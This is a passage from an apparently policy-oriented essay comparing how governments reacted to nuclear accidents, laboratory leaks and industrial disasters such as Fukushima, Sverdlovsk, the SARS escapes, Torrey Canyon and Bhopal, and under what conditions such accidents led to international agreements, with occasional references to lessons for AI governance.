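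TEPCO had warnings before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. In 2008 its engineers used a government earthquake forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked a society of civil engineers to study the question and postponed any construction.

Japanese people call the belief that had protected these decisions *anzen shinwa*, the "safety myth". Utilities and ministries had told towns near reactors that a severe accident could not happen, so a utility that added a safeguard seemed to be admitting that its plant had been unsafe. This overconfidence began as reassurance for the public, but it became a reason for engineers to leave known risks alone. In October 2012 TEPCO acknowledged that it had feared adding safeguards would alarm local people and strengthen lawsuits against it.

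Parliament created its own inquiry, the first of its kind in Japan's constitutional history, under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former head of the national science council. The National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) interviewed more than 1,100 people. It called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

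The commission also found that Japanese regulators learned of American safety measures but did not pass them on to the utilities. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC had ordered American plants to prepare, with portable pumps and other equipment, for the loss of large areas of a site to fire or explosion. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted these measures.

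In the English version of the report, Kurokawa called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that blaming a culture lets particular officials escape responsibility. The cultural explanation also gave foreigners a reason to think they had little to learn from the disaster, although the commission's finding that regulators were too close to the industry applied much more widely.

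In 2015 the IAEA's director general, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, wrote that a major cause of the Fukushima accident was the widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". Few official inquiries have traced an accident so directly to a country's confidence in itself. Japanese courts did not find a culprit, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives. Japan has mostly blamed its institutions, whereas the Soviet Union jailed operators after Chernobyl.

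### Japan's shutdown and restarts

Japan's reactors closed gradually, without a single order. Each had to stop for a routine inspection about once a year, and after the accident local governors and the cabinet would not let them restart. Japan had lost four reactors at Fukushima, and by May 2012 none of the remaining 50 was running. Two at Ohi, near Kyoto, ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then the country had no nuclear power for nearly two years.

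In September 2012 the government replaced the old regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. Its standards of July 2013 required utilities to:

- recalculate the earthquakes and tsunamis their plants might face;
- prepare for a meltdown, including backup power and ways to relieve pressure;
- bring old reactors up to the new standards;
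- seek approval to run any reactor beyond 40 years.

Japanese utilities have permanently retired 21 of the 54 reactors they had before the accident, including all ten at the two Fukushima stations. The government expects compensation, clean-up and decommissioning to cost more than 20 trillion yen. In November 2024 the Nuclear Regulation Authority formally rejected a restart application for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

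Japan has also regained much of its earlier confidence. In 2012 a centre-left government proposed to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but its conservative successor dropped the plan. In August 2015 Sendai 1 became the first reactor to restart under the new standards, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. A law passed in 2023 allows some reactors to run for more than 60 years. The energy plan of February 2025 dropped an earlier promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power as far as possible.

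In January 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, for the first time since the Fukushima accident. An alarm sounded as operators withdrew control rods, so TEPCO shut the reactor down within about a day and tried again in February. The same month as the first restart, Chubu Electric admitted that it might have used improperly selected earthquake data in its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, and the nuclear regulator halted its review. The accident made the regulator stronger, but at least one utility may still have treated safety calculations as an obstacle to a restart.

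Japan did accept one notable obligation to other states. In January 2015 it joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a treaty that sets common liability rules and creates a shared fund for victims. Japan's joining brought the treaty into force. The United States had wanted this for years, partly because American companies hoped to work on the clean-up without the risk of being sued. The treaty provides compensation after accidents but does not limit how Japan runs its reactors.

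### How other countries responded to Fukushima

Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only months before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Within days of the accident she suspended the extension and had the oldest reactors taken off the grid. In June parliament voted to close all 17 reactors by 2022, eight of them immediately. The energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine briefly delayed the exit, and the last three closed in April 2023.

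Merkel, a physicist, said Fukushima had shown that even a highly developed country like Japan could not safely control the risks. She could no longer set such an accident apart as a Soviet one, as she could with Chernobyl. Germany's reactor safety commission had found the country's plants fairly robust, so the government was not acting on evidence of a new fault at home.

Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement when Merkel made her decision, and a Social Democratic and Green government had legislated an exit in 2002. An important state election was due in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the accident, and the Greens won the premiership there. Fukushima probably changed Merkel's mind, but it returned Germany to a policy that many voters already wanted.

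The United States kept its reactors running after Fukushima. An NRC staff task force concluded in July 2011 that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the country, but in March 2012 the agency ordered all plants to prepare for a long loss of power. Owners bought portable pumps and generators and set up two national equipment depots. The NRC had demanded much less after Chernobyl. One likely reason for the difference is that 23 American reactors had the same type of containment as the older units at Fukushima. The owners of those reactors also had to fit stronger vents. China suspended approvals of new reactors within a week of the accident, inspected its plants and resumed approvals in late 2012.

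The European Union tested all its reactors against earthquakes, floods and the loss of power and cooling, and Switzerland and Ukraine took part. National regulators reviewed the plants, and then teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' work. In October 2012 the European Commission reported that nearly every plant needed improvements, at a total cost of €10 to 25 billion. In four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. The tests found these weaknesses because governments had let foreign experts look for them. In 2014 the EU amended its nuclear safety directive to require members to review one another's plants on a chosen topic at least every six years. This binding obligation followed an accident abroad, but it applies to close partners that already shared a legal system.

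Worldwide agreement was harder to reach. In June 2011 Amano proposed that IAEA experts review one reactor in ten, chosen at random, over three years. Governments made the reviews voluntary in the action plan they adopted that September.

Switzerland then tried to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the 1994 treaty on preventing accidents. Its proposal would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. Governments would also have had to check existing plants against these aims to identify improvements. That could have been expensive for countries with many old reactors.

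The parties met in Vienna in February 2015 but could not agree on the Swiss amendment. The United States and Russia were among the main opponents. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave some states bound by the new text and others by the old one. The parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. It repeats the Swiss objective for new plants and asks governments to assess existing plants regularly and make "reasonably practicable" improvements in good time. It is not legally binding, but governments agreed to report on it at the convention's review meetings.

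Switzerland, whose only meltdown had been in a small experimental reactor in 1969, wanted the stricter rule. The United States resisted it, as did Russia, which had inherited most of the Soviet nuclear industry. First-hand experience of a serious accident had not made either country more willing to accept obligations to other states. Both had spent heavily on their own repairs and had many reactors that a new rule might affect.

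### Did accidents stop countries building reactors?

An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, cites statistical estimates of how nuclear accidents affected reactor construction as part of a discussion of the danger of a public backlash against AI. Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 per cent fall in construction worldwide, and countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. These figures suggest that governments learn a great deal from accidents abroad.

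Zsuzsanna Csereklyei (2014) reached a different result for Three Mile Island in *Measuring the Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*. She found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, while Three Mile Island had no comparable effect. National records fit her result better, because American orders had collapsed before 1979 and France began building more than twenty reactors between the two accidents.

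Chernobyl's effect is also hard to isolate. A writer in the IAEA Bulletin, apparently Soviet, described nuclear development as "frozen in our country", much as in the United States after Three Mile Island. But the Soviet economy was failing by then, and its failure soon undid Eastern Europe's building plans as well. In the West, natural gas was cheap in the late 1980s and 1990s, and many countries already had enough power stations. Because every country experienced Chernobyl at the same time, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, a problem that also affects the study of American outages.

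A worldwide total can also depend on the decisions of a few governments. Work began on 16 reactors worldwide in 2010 and on four in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident. China started ten of the 16 in 2010 and none in 2011, because its government had suspended approvals. By 2013 the world total had risen to ten.

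## What have laboratory leaks done to national confidence?

A government can keep its confidence more easily after a laboratory leak than after a reactor meltdown. A reactor accident leaves a wrecked building and fallout that foreign instruments can trace, while an escaped germ may leave only sick people, who could have caught the disease somewhere else. Laboratories also have far more accidents than reactors do, and most of them hurt nobody, so scientists and officials can get used to them.

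### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill with smallpox, ten months after the world's last natural case. She worked one floor above a laboratory that held the virus. The laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, killed himself, and Parker died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered.

Within a week of the diagnosis, the government asked the bacteriologist R. A. Shooter to investigate. In *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, Shooter (1980) had no doubt that the virus came from the laboratory, but he could not establish how it reached Parker. It may have risen about eight feet through a duct to a room where she used the telephone every day, or a colleague may have carried it to her on hands or clothes. A doctoral student had been handling the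 virus without Bedson's supervision, and staff did some of the work outside the safety cabinet. They were hurrying through 22 extra strains because the laboratory's smallpox work was due to end that year.

Shooter also criticised the national committee that had approved the laboratory in 1976, although four of the six investigators sat on that committee. Its inspector had spent half a day at the laboratory and seen nobody at work in the smallpox room. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing facilities, but the committee let it continue because of experts' "firmly held belief" that smallpox work was safe without them. According to Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021), Bedson belonged to the official body that demanded such safeguards.

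The experts had reasons to doubt that belief. In 1973 smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. In 1966 an outbreak that infected 73 people had apparently begun with another photographer in Parker's department, and the university had held no formal inquiry.

Shooter traced the accident to the British system of control as well as to one laboratory, and he wanted fresh inspections of every laboratory that held the most dangerous germs. The safety regulator prosecuted the university, but the magistrates dismissed the case, and the university claimed that this cleared it of any fault. Ministers published Shooter's findings in July 1980 with a foreword that described the route of infection as unexplained.

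The government still changed the rules. It replaced the advisory committee because of Shooter's report, according to Hansard (1981), the record of Parliament. New regulations in 1981 also required laboratories to notify the regulator of any work with smallpox and similar germs. Notification had previously been voluntary. These changes were not very expensive, since only one British laboratory still held smallpox. Even so, the government had not found all the virus. In December 1985, according to Hansard (1986), seven ampoules labelled smallpox and dated 1952 turned up in a cardboard box at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, where the 1973 escape had begun.

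Laboratories around the world were giving up the virus in these years. A chapter of the official history of smallpox eradication by the World Health Organization (WHO), *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, contains these figures:

| Year | Laboratories known to hold smallpox virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| End of 1977 | 18 |
| End of 1978 | 13 |
| End of 1979 | 7 |
| End of 1981 | 4 |
| End of 1983 | 2 |

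Most of the decline in the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus came before Parker fell ill. In 1976 the WHO's member states had asked laboratories that didn't need the virus to destroy it, because eradication was close. The Birmingham accident made the remaining laboratories act faster. Five of the last eight in Europe gave up their stocks in 1979. According to the WHO history, their directors' attitudes changed because of Bedson's suicide and the press coverage.

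In 1980 governments also accepted that any laboratory keeping the smallpox virus should report to the WHO every year and admit its inspectors. The last two holders were in Atlanta and Moscow, so both Cold War rivals agreed to international inspection of a dangerous laboratory. They gave up little, because almost nobody needed the virus any more, and the arrangement rested on resolutions rather than a treaty. Neither country has destroyed its stock, although a WHO committee recommended it in 1987.

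### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979

Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock. Its spores can kill people who breathe them in, which made it attractive to weapons designers. In April 1979 spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that people from the Soviet weapons programme later attributed the leak to maintenance staff failing to replace a filter in a vent.

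Officials told the public that people had eaten meat from infected animals. They put up posters about uninspected meat, burned meat at checkpoints and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

Boris Yeltsin, then the party chief in Sverdlovsk, later said that he went to see Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, after the accident. Andropov phoned the defence minister and told him to scrap the production facilities. Instead, the military moved the work to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, and developed a strain three times as lethal. American specialists later estimated that the Stepnogorsk factory could make 300 tons of spores in 220 days. The accident had convinced Soviet leaders to stop making anthrax in a city of more than a million people, but not to end production altogether.

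Soviet officials also had a reason to lie that did not apply at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans developing and stockpiling germ weapons, so an accident at an anthrax factory was evidence that it had broken the treaty. Running a nuclear power station was legal, so the government could admit to an accident at one.

After an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported the deaths, American intelligence analysts went back to satellite images from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The United States made the accusation publicly in March 1980. The Soviet news agency TASS replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying". Several independent scientists also doubted the American case. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a long-standing opponent of germ weapons, told the Senate as late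 as 1989 that he found the Soviet account plausible.

The quarrel helped to produce an agreement. In September 1986 the convention's members met in Geneva and promised to exchange information about their most secure laboratories and about unusual outbreaks of disease. These confidence-building measures were meant to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. Meselson, writing for the United Nations research institute UNIDIR (1991), said both superpowers had played a leading and constructive part.

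The Geneva meeting ended on 26 September, the day governments adopted the two nuclear accident conventions in Vienna. But the Soviet Union promised openness about laboratories while running the world's largest germ weapons programme, and the measures did not let anyone check whether it was keeping that promise. Moscow accepted them without admitting the accident or changing its system, so its agreement clearly did not reflect lost confidence.

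The openness that followed Chernobyl did not reach the weapons laboratories. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes papers kept by a Communist Party Central Committee official. In December 1989 senior officials decided to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on natural causes. The next month the foreign ministry suggested telling the Americans that the accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that exchanging information would contradict everything the government had said. The ministry withdrew the idea the following day. In May 1990 a Politburo member sent Gorbachev a memo about the programme that was so selective that Hoffman counts it as lying to the president.

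As president of independent Russia, Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were right. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that American analysts took this as final vindication. Yeltsin also let Meselson's team into the city.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, worked without the confiscated records. They used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead compiled for compensation. They mapped where 66 patients had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell inside a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19. Five of those 60 lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended army reserve classes beside the compound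 from Monday 2 April. That Monday was the only day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses when the wind blew steadily along the strip. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres away. Contaminated meat could not explain that pattern, and Meselson gave up his earlier view.

In September 1992, after the fall of the Soviet state and thirteen years after the accident, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to suspected sites. This was a real obligation to former rivals, but the visits stopped within a few years. Yeltsin's admission didn't bind the Russian military. In 1998 a general responsible for biological defence told an interviewer that he had modelled three explanations on a computer, and that the most likely was sabotage meant to discredit the institute.

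### The SARS escapes, 2003 and 2004

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus. It spread from southern China in 2002 and killed nearly 800 people before the WHO declared it under control in July 2003. Within the next ten months, the virus infected staff at laboratories in three cities:

- **Singapore, September 2003.** A graduate student who was working on West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. Nobody else fell ill.
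- **Taipei, December 2003.** A researcher at a military institute became infected, apparently while cleaning up spilled waste. He flew to a conference in Singapore before doctors diagnosed him, but he infected nobody.
- **Beijing, March and April 2004.** Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology caught the virus, apparently in separate incidents, as a WHO spokesman says in Walgate, in *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice*. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. The government reported nine cases, although a later count found 11.

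Singapore asked an international panel to review its laboratories, accepted that their standards were at fault, and passed a law on dangerous germs in 2005. It took these steps after a single case, in which the patient recovered.

The Chinese government also moved quickly, announcing the outbreak on 22 April and closing the laboratory the next day. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) describes a joint team of Chinese and WHO investigators entering the institute in protective suits. It was unclear how the two researchers had been infected, because neither was known to have worked with live virus. The health ministry concluded that staff had tried to kill the virus with a method they had not properly tested, then taken it out of the secure laboratory and used it in an ordinary one. The ministry disciplined five officials, and the head of the national disease control centre resigned.

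In November 2004 the government issued national rules for laboratories that handle germs. They sorted germs and laboratories into four grades each, required approval for experiments with the most dangerous germs, and gave people who stored or transported such material two hours to report a loss or leak. The government did not stop at the resignations, so it seems to have wanted more than someone to blame.

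The leak was probably not the main reason for this response. In the spring of 2003 the government had admitted hiding the SARS epidemic and dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing, so by 2004 officials already knew how much concealment could harm them. They invited the foreign investigators but did not commit to doing so again.

### American lapses in 2014 and the research pause

The United States had three embarrassing laboratory lapses in the summer of 2014. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, found that one of its Atlanta laboratories had sent out anthrax samples without making sure the bacteria were dead. About 80 workers may have been exposed. On 1 July a government scientist clearing a storeroom near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s, at least two of which still contained live virus. A week later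 the CDC disclosed that an influenza laboratory had accidentally mixed a dangerous bird flu virus into a mild one and sent the mixture to another agency, where it killed chickens. Staff knew about the mistake for about six weeks before they told the CDC's director, Tom Frieden.

Nobody fell ill, so all three were near misses. Frieden still closed the two CDC laboratories and stopped shipments from the agency's most secure laboratories. He told Congress that the CDC had treated earlier mistakes as isolated and had missed the pattern. He was as direct about his own system's failings as anyone in this history, though such admissions are easier to make when nobody has died.

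In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives germs new abilities. The pause covered experiments that might make influenza, SARS or the related MERS virus more harmful or easier to spread through the air among mammals. Scientists had argued about such work since 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets. None of that year's lapses involved an enhanced virus, but officials had less reason to trust their best laboratories with more dangerous germs after learning that those laboratories could mislay smallpox.

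The pause affected about 20 projects, and the government soon exempted several of them. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and set up a panel to review risky proposals before they were funded. The panel reviewed only a handful over the next few years.

An accident discovered in 2015 did create a small obligation to another country. The US Army found that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for years, to nearly 200 laboratories, and that one sample had gone to an American air base in South Korea. After protests there, the two governments agreed that American forces would notify the South Korean government before bringing in such samples. The rule covers only American forces in South Korea, an ally with a specific grievance.

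President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. It also suspended such research in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy, which was due by early September. Officials had still not issued it in early 2026, and the suspension remained in place. The order shows some doubt about American laboratories, but the administration presented it mainly as protection against another leak like the one it believes happened in Wuhan.

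### The dispute over the origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019. Nobody has established whether the virus reached people from an animal or from a laboratory, so it cannot count as an accident at home for China.

Many virologists favour an animal origin, as with SARS. The earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market, even those with no known link to it. Most of the positive swabs came from the part of the market that sold live wild animals, and some contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can carry the virus. Bats in Laos and southern China carry close relatives of the virus. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, where officials removed the live animals before testing them. The known cases may also cluster near the market because investigators looked there first.

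The case that COVID-19 came from a laboratory begins with location. The Wuhan Institute of Virology held one of the world's largest collections of SARS-like viruses, and the bats that carry the closest known relatives of the COVID-19 virus live many hundreds of kilometres away. The institute's scientists did some coronavirus work with only moderate safety precautions. In 2018 it was a partner in an American grant proposal to give such viruses a feature that helps the COVID-19 virus enter human cells and that its closest known relatives lack. The proposal was not funded, and there is no public evidence that anyone did the work. There is also no evidence that the institute held the virus or an ancestor close enough to have become it. The institute denies that it did, but outsiders have not been able to check its records.

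US intelligence agencies disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The FBI, the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA have leaned towards a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence. In 2023, four other agencies leaned towards an animal origin, also with low confidence. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information the group had requested.

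The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 has damaged cooperation whichever explanation is right. After Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods. A joint team from the WHO and China visited Wuhan in early 2021 and called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. Critics in *Science* that May, quoted in the Medical Independent, pointed out that only four of the report's 313 pages dealt with that possibility. The WHO's director-general agreed that the question needed more work and proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, which China refused. In 2004, China had let WHO investigators into a Beijing institute after acknowledging that it was the likely source of that year's SARS outbreak.

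The United States and China now each place the accident in the other's territory. In April 2025 the White House replaced a public information site about Covid-19 with a page declaring that the virus had come from a Wuhan laboratory. The same month China published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. Each government had lowered its opinion of its rival's competence more than its opinion of its own, which in Tan's model of rival states increases the temptation to race.

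### Why no treaty requires a state to report a leak

No treaty requires countries to report laboratory accidents the way the early notification convention requires them to report nuclear accidents. The closest thing is the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005, largely because China had hidden the SARS epidemic, and the new version took effect in 2007.

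A government has to ask four questions about an unusual health event on its territory:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza must always be reported, even if it came from a laboratory, so today's rules would have required Britain in 1978 and China in 2004 to report their patients. The CDC's contaminated influenza sample and the forgotten vials near Washington would probably not have qualified, because nobody was sick. The WHO can ask a government questions about a suspected leak and offer help, but it cannot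 enter a laboratory without permission.

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids germ weapons but sets no safety standards for lawful research. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, and NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that the lack of one has allowed blatant violations. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials thought it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Governments' 1986 promise to report unusual outbreaks still stands, but many submit nothing.

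A duty to report laboratory accidents would also be harder to write than the nuclear one. American laboratories alone report around 200 possible exposures or releases a year involving the most tightly regulated germs, and very few lead to an infection. Negotiators would have to choose a threshold that covered the dangerous incidents without requiring too much paperwork for the rest. When people do fall ill, a government may not know whether a laboratory was responsible. If it admits that one was, it risks travel bans, lawsuits and possibly the suspicion that it was making weapons, for which Sverdlovsk is a precedent.

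In May 2025, governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty text prompted by COVID-19, by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. It asks each country to plan for preventing pandemics, including those that could start with an accidental release of germs from a laboratory. It deals at greater length with health workers, vaccines and the sharing of virus samples. It creates no duty to report a leak and gives the WHO no power to inspect a laboratory. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt an annex on samples, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

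China voted for the agreement. The United States had already left the negotiations, and completed its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2026. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that reckless experiments overseas had caused the pandemic, and offered to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system.

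## Why do some accidents lead to agreements while others are explained away?

Governments signed two treaties within five months of Chernobyl but have never signed one that requires them to report laboratory leaks. The number of deaths does not explain the difference. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed far more people in one night than Chernobyl did in its first months, but it led to a treaty only after more than eight years, and few countries have joined it. Political scientists have looked instead at what was already in place when a disaster happened.

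### Problems, solutions and politics

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials suddenly take up a subject they have ignored for years. He drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. In his account, three things develop largely apart from one another:

- Officials come to see something as a problem, often because of a disaster or a startling statistic.
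- Specialists work out solutions, sometimes years before anyone in power wants one.
- The politics become favourable because the public mood shifts, new leaders take office or interest groups change sides.

When a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics come together, Kingdon says a "policy window" opens, and somebody has to attach the solution to the problem before it closes. The window can close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon also found that a disaster seldom changes policy on its own and usually has to strengthen a worry that officials already had.

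Chernobyl fits this account well, because experts had already written most of the early notification convention as IAEA guidelines. But Kingdon studied a single government, which can bind its citizens by passing a law, whereas a treaty needs the consent of every state it binds, including the one that had the accident.

Ben Norman extended the idea to treaties in an essay for The Option Space, an online publication about AI and international relations. He wanted to know whether a warning shot in AI would lead to an international agreement, so he compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. He concluded that an agreement is more likely when five conditions are already in place:

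1. An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a text.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' political incentives favour cooperation.
5. A technical or legal solution is ready.

Norman calls this a rough map rather than a predictive model. He thinks the IAEA was essential to the speed of the 1986 conventions. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to find a host acceptable to both sides of the Cold War, and the agency employed both nuclear experts and treaty drafters. By comparison, governments took nine years to negotiate the United Nations convention on the law of the sea. The treaty banning landmines took 14 months, even though its procedure was designed to be fast.

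### The earlier cases compared

In this table, the first four columns after the accident's name cover the four steps and the last five cover Norman's conditions. Several entries are judgement calls. COVID-19 is missing because nobody has established that it began with an accident.

| Accident | Became known | Leaders blamed own system | Costly changes | Duties to other states | Institution | Clear cause | Harm abroad | Aligned politics | Ready solution |
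|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham smallpox, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Few | Weak | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | After 13 years | No | No | Weak | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | In private | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing SARS, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
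| US laboratory lapses, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Yes |

Blaming their own systems for an accident did not lead governments to take on duties towards other states. American leaders after Three Mile Island, Chinese leaders after the Beijing leak and Japanese leaders after Fukushima admitted faults in their systems and paid for changes, but accepted few or no new international obligations. After Chernobyl, Soviet leaders publicly blamed the staff but signed two treaties.

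An institution and a clear cause were not enough to produce an agreement either. The IAEA existed at the time of Three Mile Island in 1979, as it did at the time of Chernobyl in 1986, and nobody doubted where the radiation had come from. A suitable institution mainly affects how quickly governments can agree once they want to, but a disputed cause can prevent agreement altogether, as the quarrels over Sverdlovsk and COVID-19 show.

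Harm abroad seems to matter most, because it gives other governments a reason to make demands. Chernobyl was the only one of the seven accidents that did serious harm in other countries, and the only one that quickly led to binding duties.

The burden an agreement places on states matters almost as much. No smallpox had crossed a border in 1978, yet both superpowers accepted inspections of their smallpox laboratories, which were only a small burden. The treaty amendment that Switzerland proposed after Fukushima was already drafted, but it could have been expensive, and it failed. When people say the politics were aligned, they often mean that the agreement demanded little. An analyst should estimate the burden before negotiations start, because once the result is known, anyone can explain it by saying that the politics were or were not aligned.

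### Four more cases

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon, carrying about 120,000 tons of crude oil, hit a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The oil polluted about 120 miles of Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy. In *Ships that Changed the Law*, the Australian judge Steven Rares (2017) describes how little the law could do about the spill. The ship belonged to a company in Bermuda, flew the Liberian flag and had an Italian crew. It had sunk, so Britain could not seize it to secure a claim. A government lawyer eventually caught one of its sister ships in Singapore. The owners could also limit their liability in England to about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what Britain and France wanted.

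Britain asked the United Nations shipping body, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), for new rules. The IMO's *Liability and compensation* explains that the body set up a legal committee, and that a 1969 conference adopted a convention making shipowners liable for oil pollution. A fund financed by oil importers followed in 1971. According to the IOPC Funds' *Special Session to Commemorate the 1971 Fund* (2018), the accident also led to a convention allowing coastal states to act against ships in distress that threaten them with serious pollution.

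All five of Norman's conditions held. Maritime lawyers drafted a text alongside the committee, and oil companies had been discussing a voluntary compensation scheme before the wreck, as a shipping lawyer recalls in *Pollution at Sea*. But no government had to doubt its own competence, because Britain and France were victims, and shipowners and oil importers would pay. Even so, agreement took 32 months, and the liability convention did not enter into force until 1975.

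Bhopal met fewer of the conditions. On the night of 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that at least 3,800 people died immediately and that several safety systems were out of action. Staff had turned off the device that neutralised escaping gas and drained the unit that cooled the tank, and the flare system had not worked for three months. The American parent company, Union Carbide, blamed its Indian subsidiary and then suggested sabotage. But the Indian government owned 22 per cent of the subsidiary, and local officials had known of safety problems but had not wanted to burden a large employer.

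After the Bhopal gas disaster, India passed a general environmental law in 1986. The United States required its own companies to plan for emergencies and tell the public which chemicals they used, partly because of Bhopal, according to *Learning from the past to plan for the future*. No gas had crossed a border, and each country could treat the disaster as mainly the other's failure. *Employee participation in achieving industrial safety and health* names Bhopal as a major reason for the *Convention (No.174) concerning the Prevention of Major Industrial Accidents*, a 1993 treaty of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations labour agency. The Dutch government's register of the treaty's members, *Convention concerning the prevention of major industrial accidents*, lists only 19. India ratified the treaty in 2008, and the United States is not on the list.

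The Sandoz fire comes closest to the familiar account of an accident that humbles a country and leads it to cooperate. On 1 November 1986 a warehouse belonging to the Swiss chemical company Sandoz burned down near Basel. Water from the fire hoses carried about 30 tonnes of pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish for some 400 kilometres downstream. The company had kept the chemicals in a building designed for machinery, without adequate smoke detectors or sprinklers. The Swiss environment office, FOEN, says in *Schweizerhalle* (2016) that nobody tried to alert people across the German and French borders and that Sandoz called the stored substances mostly harmless. The Rhine alarm came almost a day late, according to UN Today. The chemist Walter Giger writes in *The Rhine red, the fish dead* (2009) that the fire destroyed "the myth of immunity of Switzerland" from such catastrophes.

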